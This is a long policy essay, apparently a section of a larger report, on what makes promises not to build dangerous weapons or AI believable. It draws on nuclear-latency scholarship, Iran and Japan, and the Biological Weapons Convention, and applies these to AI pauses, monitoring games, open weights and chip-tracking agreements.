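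Greenblatt's figure also compares a world with such models to one without them, rather than measuring the effect of a single release. If an equally dangerous open model would have come out three months later anyway, the earlier release adds about three months of exposure. At his rate, that means 25,000 expected deaths, which is still an enormous number for one company's decision. He guesses that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it as long as models only help amateurs.

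He expected open releases to do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy and sustain themselves without human help. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic measures something slightly different, but it suggests that the best closed models may already have reached the first threshold, and open models are only months behind.

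## Why is a promise not to acquire a weapon harder to believe from a state that could acquire it quickly?

A promise not to acquire a weapon is harder to believe from a state that could acquire it quickly, because other states would have little time to react if it broke its word. If it needed ten years, they could trust it for now and change their minds later, but if it needed only a month, they would have to rely almost entirely on the promise. The faster state's intentions may be no worse, but misjudging them would be more dangerous. Diplomats and political scientists have argued about this since 1946, mostly over nuclear weapons.

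### A ban that rested on good faith

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had committed to seeking international control of them. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal worked out what that would require in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The committee unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check for compliance.

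The committee's main reason was that developing nuclear power and developing bombs involve much of the same work, such as mining uranium, processing it and running reactors. A country could do nearly all of this legally, and only its promise would keep it from building a weapon. The committee thought this put "an enormous pressure upon national good faith". Suspicion would also make cheating more likely, since a country that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own.

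The committee doubted that inspectors could relieve this pressure. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plants, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to track scientists, and probably students. The committee expected few talented people to want such dreary work.

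It was probably too gloomy about that, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. But the worry about hidden work was sound. Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War revealed a surprisingly large Iraqi weapons programme, as the former American official Christopher Ford (2024) recalls in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove that they intended to make a weapon. The report calls such a violation a "red light".

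The authority could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil. The committee therefore proposed spreading them among countries, keeping stocks small and storing material in forms unsuitable for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Its rivals could use that time to respond, and they would have similar plants of their own. Ford reads this as a plan for countries to deter one another through their ability to build bombs, without having built any.

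The committee also thought that sharing the United States' theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or hardly any time, because the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years.

The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan at the United Nations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, took roughly the approach that the committee had rejected. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, keep their own plants and accept inspections. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts only ten states that have ever obtained nuclear weapons. That is far fewer than the committee would have predicted, although alliances and pressure from the superpowers probably contributed.

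### Why a sincere promise can fail

The committee had noticed that distrust could arise without anyone having bad intentions. James Fearon explained how in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One reason is the commitment problem, in which two states may both prefer a certain deal but know that one of them will later have a reason to break it.

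Suppose two states divide something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 10 units. This year the rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war. From next year it would have a 70% chance, perhaps because of a new weapon. The winner takes everything, and war costs each side 1 unit. (The numbers are an illustration and not Fearon's.)

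If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units, and the rising state can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave the rival 65% every year, worth 6.5 units to the rival and 3.5 to the rising state. But next year the rival could expect only 2 units from a war, so the rising state could push the rival's share down to 20%. Even if the rising state gave the rival everything this year, peace would bring the rival only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units. That is less than the 6 it can expect from fighting now, so the rival attacks, even though both sides would prefer the 65% split.

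In general, the rival attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the rival's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only from 30% to 31%, the left side would be negative and the rival would have no reason to fight. The incentive to fight comes from a large, sudden change in power. Powell (2006) argues that such changes underlie every kind of commitment problem that Fearon described.

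A state that could build a decisive weapon within a month is like the rising state, except that it can choose when to rise. Short of war, its rivals may start their own weapons programmes or refuse to sign a treaty.

Neither side in Fearon's model misreads the other, so better communication can't solve the problem. The rising state may want peace, and its rival may know that. But the rival fears a future attack less than the terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

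States often keep promises because they will need each other's cooperation later. That reason disappears if the first betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

A rising state may gain by limiting its own future strength, since it avoids being attacked. A state that wants others to believe its promise therefore has a reason to give up some of the capacity that makes them doubt it. But Fearon doesn't think that fear of a rival's growth usually causes wars by itself. He argues that in 1914, Germany's fear of Russia's growing army made it more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

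### Threatening and reassuring at the same time

Some governments want others to believe they might build a bomb. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied states that used this possibility to get something from the United States. Japan wanted Okinawa back, South Korea wanted American troops to stay, and North Korea wanted help with energy. Each had to convince Washington that it would move towards a bomb if refused and hold back if its demand was met.

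Greater nuclear capacity makes a state's threat to build a weapon easier to believe, but it also makes a promise not to build one harder to believe. A country that can't make bomb material can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with a large stock of it has to go to great lengths to show that it will stop. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) finds the best balance around the point at which a country can first make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. After that point, each technical step makes it harder to give a convincing promise. Nuclear programmes also become harder to redirect as they mature. Volpe's evidence comes from historical studies of three countries, so the exact position of the balance is uncertain, but the conflict between threatening and reassuring doesn't depend on it.

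The simplest way for a state to reassure others would be to do without the plants that make fissile material. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling this technology to countries that didn't already have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration then tried to make some nuclear cooperation deals conditional on a promise to forgo it. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), but Washington found other countries harder to persuade.

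Countries may want to keep the plants because they hope being close to a bomb will deter attack. Matthew Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways it could.

| Method | What the state implies | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | "If you do this, we will build a bomb" | Useless if others think the bomb is coming anyway | In 1961 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said it would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them |
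| Deterrence by delayed attack | "If you attack, we will build a bomb and use it" | The attacker may win first | Japan, which could probably build a simple bomb during a long crisis |
| Deterrence by doubt | "We may already have a bomb" | May provoke the attack it should prevent | In 1991 the American commander in the Gulf feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device |

A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. Fuhrmann quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that "one more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. Deterrence by proliferation therefore requires reassurance. A rival that believes the country has already decided to build a bomb gains nothing by holding back, and may want to strike before the bomb is ready. Reassurance matters less for the other two methods, though it still makes a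 preventive attack less likely. But a country that convinces everyone it has no bomb can't deter them by leaving them unsure whether it has one.

Fuhrmann therefore wants a country to combine the ability to make fissile material with what he calls a restrained programme. A programme is unrestrained if the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb, treat it as a national priority with broad support at home, and don't intend to turn back. A country can signal restraint by joining and complying with the NPT, and by avoiding work only a weapon would need, such as preparing a test site.

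Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about capacity, arguing in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) that being technically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, as long as others believe in the country's restraint. That is possible, but being closer also makes restraint harder to believe. Rivals would see less activity between a decision to build a bomb and success, so they have to trust the country's restraint on weaker evidence.

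### Evidence from near-nuclear states

Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never did. In their statistical analysis, rivalries, alliances and economic capacity predicted which countries acquired the technology, while energy needs generally did not. A government's claim that its enrichment plant is purely civilian has therefore often been false. But many of the 17 states with weapons programmes stopped before they had a bomb.

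Mehta and Whitlark (2017) tested whether this capacity protects the countries that have it. They combined measures of enrichment and reprocessing capacity with data on military disputes and bargaining between states. Countries with the capacity were no less likely to become targets in violent disputes, and they were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) had used a different research design and found that these countries were targets less often.

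Fuhrmann's book uses 20 case studies and new statistical models, and reaches a more conditional result in which the effects of having the technology depend on whether the programme is restrained. Countries with the technology and a restrained programme had fewer crises and, if they were American allies, hosted more American troops. Their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons and moved their foreign policies closer to those of the countries with the technology. Countries with the technology and an unrestrained programme got less reliable protection and ran a higher risk of preventive attack and arms races. Laboratory-scale work alone helped much less than a larger plant.

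Both sets of results can be right. Suppose the capacity cuts a restrained country's yearly chance of a dispute from 5% to 3% and raises an unrestrained one's from 5% to 7%. A study that pooled equal numbers of both would find no effect. Fuhrmann objects that earlier studies, including his own with Tkach, didn't identify when latency deters, and he doubts that they established cause and effect.

Fuhrmann's results have weaknesses too. Historians can often establish whether a government had decided to build a bomb, but its rivals had to guess at the time. Countries may also show restraint because they are in safer regions or have strong allies, which would reduce the number of crises anyway. Since Fuhrmann's theory predicts small and inconsistent benefits, a few failures can't refute it. His finding that suspicion is dangerous agrees with what Mehta and Whitlark found about coercion, so it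 is more secure than his finding that restraint makes latency useful.

### Paying a state to hold back

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) gives the best reason to think that a state can keep the capacity to build a weapon and still make a believable promise not to. It models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that can offer it concessions. In the model, the promise holds because the state wouldn't benefit from breaking it.

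A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a bomb would bring a state benefits worth $10 billion a year, because others would have to treat it better. Building the bomb would cost $40 billion, and the state could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere. The smallest yearly concession that keeps it from building is

concession = w − rk

where w is the yearly benefit of the weapon, k is the cost of building it and r is the interest rate. Here that comes to 10 − 0.05 × 40 = $8 billion a year.

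The state could take the $8 billion and build the bomb in secret, but it would be spending $40 billion to gain an extra $2 billion a year, a 5% return that it could get anyway. The rival can't safely stop paying either. Even if it only cut the concession to $5 billion, the bomb would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a 12.5% return, and the state would build it. Spaniel argues that the threat to build keeps the concessions coming, and that both sides can share the money the state doesn't spend on weapons.

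Even without concessions, the state wouldn't build the bomb if its rival could credibly threaten a preventive war, or if the bomb cost more than $200 billion, which in this example would make it not worth building. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's short account of the argument, concludes that where neither condition holds and a deal is possible, anyone explaining why a state builds a bomb has to explain why bargaining failed.

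Spaniel, in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, gives two explanations. The first is that the state expects to lose the ability to build later. Suppose that in three years the rival will be able to destroy the state's plants, and will then have no reason to keep paying, whatever it had promised. If the state waits, it gets three payments of $8 billion. If it spends $40 billion to build, it could get $10 billion a year indefinitely, so it has a strong reason to build while it can. The second explanation is that the rival may not know how close the state is, or whether it has already started, and so may do best with an offer that sometimes proves too low.

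This complicates the advice to make a promise believable by giving up capacity. A state that dismantles its plants removes the other side's doubts but leaves it with no reason to keep making concessions. Libya traded away its centrifuges for sanctions relief in 2003. In 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its government, and Fuhrmann uses the case to show how much more freely the United States can act against a country without nuclear weapons.

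A deal can also fail if the weapon becomes cheaper. If the price of the bomb fell from $40 billion to $20 billion, the necessary concession would rise to $9 billion. An agreement fixed at $8 billion would fail, because spending $20 billion on the bomb would now bring the state an extra $2 billion a year, a return of 10%. The two sides could renegotiate if they saw the change coming. But as the cost approaches zero, the necessary concession approaches the full value of the weapon, leaving less saving to share, so a small misjudgment could end the deal. This is an inference from the simplified formula, but it fits Spaniel's finding that making weapons more expensive often leaves both sides better off, including the state that might have built them.

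### A disarmed world that could rearm

In Spaniel's model, only one state decides whether to build. If several states could build, each would have to worry that another would start first. In 1962 Schelling warned that disarmament would not remove this danger, because a country that thought its opponent might rush to rearm could start a preventive war with whatever weapons it had.

Jonathan Schell, a campaigner for disarmament, was more hopeful. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that this would still deter attacks, because the victim could rearm and retaliate, and that nobody could start a nuclear war by accident. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that such countries would instead hurry to rearm in case another did so first.

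A country that starts building a bomb first has an advantage even if its rival can build one just as fast. If the rival notices after two weeks and starts its own, the first country still finishes two weeks ahead, whether the work takes a month or a year. A longer build time still helps, because it gives the rival more time to respond before the first bomb is finished. The lead also matters less if a country can make only one or two weapons in those two weeks, which is why Acheson and Lilienthal's committee wanted small stocks of material.

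In Fearon's model, no peace can last when the gain from attacking first exceeds the combined costs of war to both sides. He doubts that this happens often. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same armies. Still, some evidence supports Schelling's worry. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's dataset contains 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. But most governments that worry about a neighbour's programme never attack it, and the nuclear powers have never all dismantled their weapons, so the dispute between Schell and Waltz remains largely theoretical.

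### Japan, Iran and biological weapons

Japan could build a nuclear weapon quickly, but most governments believe its promise not to. It has tons of separated plutonium, and in 1999 American military intelligence estimated that it could build a simple bomb within a year. Other estimates range from under six months to two years. Yet hardly anyone thinks it has decided to build one. Japan belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opens its plants to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, and has an alliance with the United States that reduces its need for a bomb.

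Japan's leaders still benefit somewhat from being able to build nuclear weapons quickly. A former defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, credited this capacity with "very great defensive deterrent functions". As vice-president, Joe Biden told the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) still ranks Japan, with Germany and the Netherlands, among the countries best placed to benefit from latency. All three countries show that a state close to a bomb can still make a believable promise not to build one, provided it seems to have little to gain by breaking that promise.

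Iran's promise was harder to believe because it had hidden nuclear work in the past. In 2015 it made an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that let it keep enriching uranium. American officials thought it could then make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year. Roughly speaking:

breakout time = (enrichment work a bomb needs − work already done on the stockpile) ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year

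The agreement limited each part that Iran controlled. For ten years it could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge. For 15 years it could keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67% purity, while weapons need about 90%. Inspectors watched the plants so that others would learn of a breach early in that year. (The target covered only the uranium. Turning it into a working weapon would take longer.)

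The limits addressed doubts about Iran's promise, but nothing comparable secured the American promise. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. This is close to what Spaniel's model predicts when one side withdraws its concessions, except that Iran moved towards a bomb without building one.

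Iran's closeness to a weapon did not protect it for long. In December 2024 Ford thought that this closeness had helped to deter President Biden from supporting an Israeli strike. The following April, Fuhrmann warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on building a bomb, and that this belief undermined Iran's attempts at deterrence and encouraged calls for an attack. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States then bombed the main enrichment sites. United Nations sanctions returned in September. By then inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, so outsiders had lost the information needed to estimate Iran's breakout time.

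Biological weapons are even harder to rule out. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping them. But it allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, because vaccine makers and hospitals need it. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends on what its owners intend, which is the test that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee had tried to avoid. Inspectors also can't monitor a biological programme by weighing a scarce material, as they could with uranium, because someone with a small sample of a microbe can grow more.

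The Biological Weapons Convention has no body to verify compliance, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and joined it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed only in 1992, about 17 years after the convention took effect.

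## What would make a promise not to build dangerous AI believable?

A promise not to build dangerous AI is believable if whoever makes it would gain little by breaking it, or if others would notice a breach in time to respond. No company or government has made a promise that clearly meets either condition. Most have promised something weaker, such as taking precautions, waiting a few weeks or continuing to talk.

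### What companies have promised

The AI industry came closest to a non-acquisition commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to define levels of severe risk they would not accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

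The word "develop" means this promise covers building as well as selling. But each company sets its own levels, judges whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite its policy. Some policies also allow weaker precautions when a rival's are weak.

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company could comply with it and still build powerful AI as fast as it can.

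Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its own security and the model's behaviour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

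Outside forecasters thought the six-week pause would make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the effect at a median of two to three days, though he suspected his model slightly underestimated it. A pause can still shorten a company's commercial lead by weeks while hardly slowing its research. Smaller-scale research continued during this one, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

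A less publicised promise might achieve more. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

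Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors so in a filing where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could confirm the dates, though a rival government might not believe them.

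Anthropic has not renounced anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it down. Hours after the essay was published, OpenAI's leaders suggested that everyone adopt flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, but they did not promise what OpenAI itself would do.

### What governments have promised

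At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between the United States and China for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The leaders of the United States and China met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could cover almost anything, and neither country has publicly promised to forgo a capability. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips.

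It helps to separate promises by what they leave in the hands of whoever makes them.

| Promise | Example | What the party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build | The promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks are too high | Chips, staff and all its existing models |
| To pause | Anthropic's six-week delay | The same, usually with more chips by the end |
| Not to deploy | Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders | The capability itself |
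| Not to use against others | A government's pledge not to threaten its rivals' survival | The capability itself |

A promise not to build dangerous AI can prevent a capability from existing, but it doesn't reduce latent capability. A pause usually increases latent capability, because the pausing party keeps buying chips. Li Gan tries to measure this problem with a model of an agreement.

### When would two countries keep a pause?

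In Gan's model of catching up, a follower's breakout time shrinks as chips accumulate. The model also includes a game between two countries that have agreed to pause, in which each can comply or secretly advance. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a further 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out. He subtracts 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
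|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other responds too late | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. So both advance and get a payoff of 1.0, though each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused.

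Monitoring can change this. Suppose that inspectors and spies would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the other country has a response window of *w* months in which a finding is still useful. The chance that the cheat escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes gets 3.2, and one who doesn't ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

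1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

The parameter ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month (0.383 ÷ 12). At that rate, a secret programme would run for an average of 31 months before anyone found it.

Such light monitoring is enough because a country loses more if its cheating is detected than it gains if it succeeds. Compared with complying, it gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection makes cheating worse than complying on average. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time at that detection rate.

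That is a poor guarantee if the capability is catastrophic. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, which is more monitoring than the countries would accept. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27 from that gain for each monthly finding, so neither would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that limit, a breakout on the first day would succeed about 51% of the time (e^(−0.056 × 12)). The agreement works by making cheating unattractive, and it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds.

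The ceiling also determines how long the agreement can last. The follower's catch-up time sets the window, which shrinks throughout the pause. Once the window falls below 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), deterrence requires more than the ceiling allows.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
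| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement fails after month 18.9, even though neither country has built a better model by then. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and verified it, the agreement could last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more.

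### What the game assumes

Gan chose the values assigned to survival and control for illustration, and no evidence supports them. The cost of monitoring is also a guess. The game is therefore more useful for explaining why an agreement may expire than for predicting when it will.

The game's most questionable assumption is that a follower wins if it overtakes the frozen leader, even temporarily. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that restarts after a 36-month pause is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it before losing it.

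The threat to respond also has to be believable. In the example, restarting is worth 1.0 and staying paused is worth 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating will restart. But in the scenario behind Gan's model, a race is much more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather stay paused than join in, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then fails at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

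Gan also fixes the leader's window at 12 months, though new chips would help a cheating leader too. If the window instead shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement fails at month 12.4. The game leaves out false alarms, and it counts the money spent on inspections but not the secrets they might expose. On the other hand, it covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to deal with each other for decades may have more reason to comply. Even with enough monitoring, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

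### How published weights weaken an agreement

An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, and the thousands of strangers who have downloaded a model have promised nothing. Gan's two countries can watch each other and threaten to resume research, but neither method works on these strangers, most of whom would not care about the threat.

Other countries may be a more serious problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Published weights are likely to shorten that time, because a country with chips but little experience could start from a strong Chinese or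 American model instead of training its own.

Published weights also let a party to such a promise secretly regain a starting point for building dangerous AI. A government that deletes its best models in front of inspectors can later download an open one, or may already have a copy. Even Kimi K3's weights would fit on a portable drive, and copying them would not take years or leave evidence, as building an enrichment plant does.

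A release during a pause shortens the response window as well. In the earlier illustration, a model published halfway between the follower and the leader cut the catch-up time to about 8.2 months. Deterrence would then require 0.047 findings a month instead of 0.032, and the window would reach the critical 6.89 months after about five months of pause, compared with about 17 without the release. (The figure of 17 differs from Gan's 18.9 because it comes from the simpler version of his formula.)

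Only models published after the countries sign can shorten the window in this way, because the follower's position already reflects earlier ones. A later release might come from a country outside the agreement, a thief who leaks a model, or a signatory that trained one before the pause. A ban on training would not cover that last case, so a pause would also need a rule about publishing, and users would lose some of the benefits of openness.

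### Would equal access remove the reason to cheat?

Supporters of openness can reply that published weights make cheating less attractive. If everyone has similar models, a country may gain little from a secret advance, and a country that fears its rival less has less reason to race.

Gan's game gives the argument some support. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 0.087 findings a month, well above the ceiling of 0.056. But the ceiling would be high enough, and the agreement could start, if equal access cut the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to about 2.9. That would reduce the extra gain from cheating by about 40%, from 0.7 to 0.4.

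Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AI with human-level ability in every field could dominate the others. If governments came to share that doubt, they would have less reason to break a promise not to build dangerous AI.

Published weights do not necessarily reduce the gain from cheating, though. They equalise countries at the published level, but a cheat gains by going beyond it. They also leave chips unequally distributed. When Gan assumes the two countries are equal in both capability and computing power, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so whether the agreement can start, and how long it lasts, depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, the agreement can't start at all. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

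Equal access therefore helps only where a small lead gives little advantage. That may be true of some kinds of hacking, if defenders can use the published models to repair their software before an attacker with a slightly better model finds the remaining flaws. It is less likely to be true of a capability that a country needs to use only once.

A fairer division of the benefits helps an agreement last more than equal capability does. If the leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain by cooperating, and the agreement fails at month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. This resembles Spaniel's finding that concessions can persuade a state not to build a weapon, and a leader could offer such concessions without publishing any weights.

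### Setting the limit by breakout time

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole field. Researchers have proposed several such tools, which affect latent capability in very different ways.

A forum proposal from September 2026 borrows the method of the Iran deal, which tried to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Negotiators would ban any model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach a gravely dangerous capability in less than two to three years. The aim is to guarantee one year, because slow institutions might need that long to react, and the extra time allows for error. If someone leaked a more efficient training method or published a banned model, the authority in charge could tighten the rules by ordering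 the deletion of the best permitted models or reducing the number of chips anyone may hold.

This plan targets latent capability directly, but it would require large sacrifices. The proposal's author thinks that AI able to improve itself without human help may be only one or two years away, so keeping it two to three years away would mean reversing some progress, starting by deleting some of the best models in use. Deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open model, so most of the extra time would have to come from cutting the number of chips. If quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, extending the breakout time from one year to three would take a ninefold cut in computing power.

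The main objection is that nobody can measure the breakout time. AI has no counterpart to the formula for Iran's uranium, and progress may speed up as each model helps build the next. The countries would have to agree on a forecast every time they adjusted the limit, and one of them would usually have more to lose from a cut.

### Limiting training and tracking chips

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s,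 which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it necessary, because otherwise algorithms would eventually improve to the point where inspectors had to monitor home computers. They hope to enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

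The rule would still leave a gap for models whose weights are already published. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could legally train either model again, but people could keep using the copies they have. They could also fine-tune them. The s1 fine-tuning described earlier took about 10¹⁹ operations on 16 chips, which is within the limit on unmonitored chips. It used a thousandth of the operations that require approval, unless inspectors also count those used to train the original model. The rule would restrict the largest open models more. For example, nobody could legally run Kimi K3 in its recommended set-up outside a monitored facility.

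Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. They think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, since a handful of people might control superintelligent AI.

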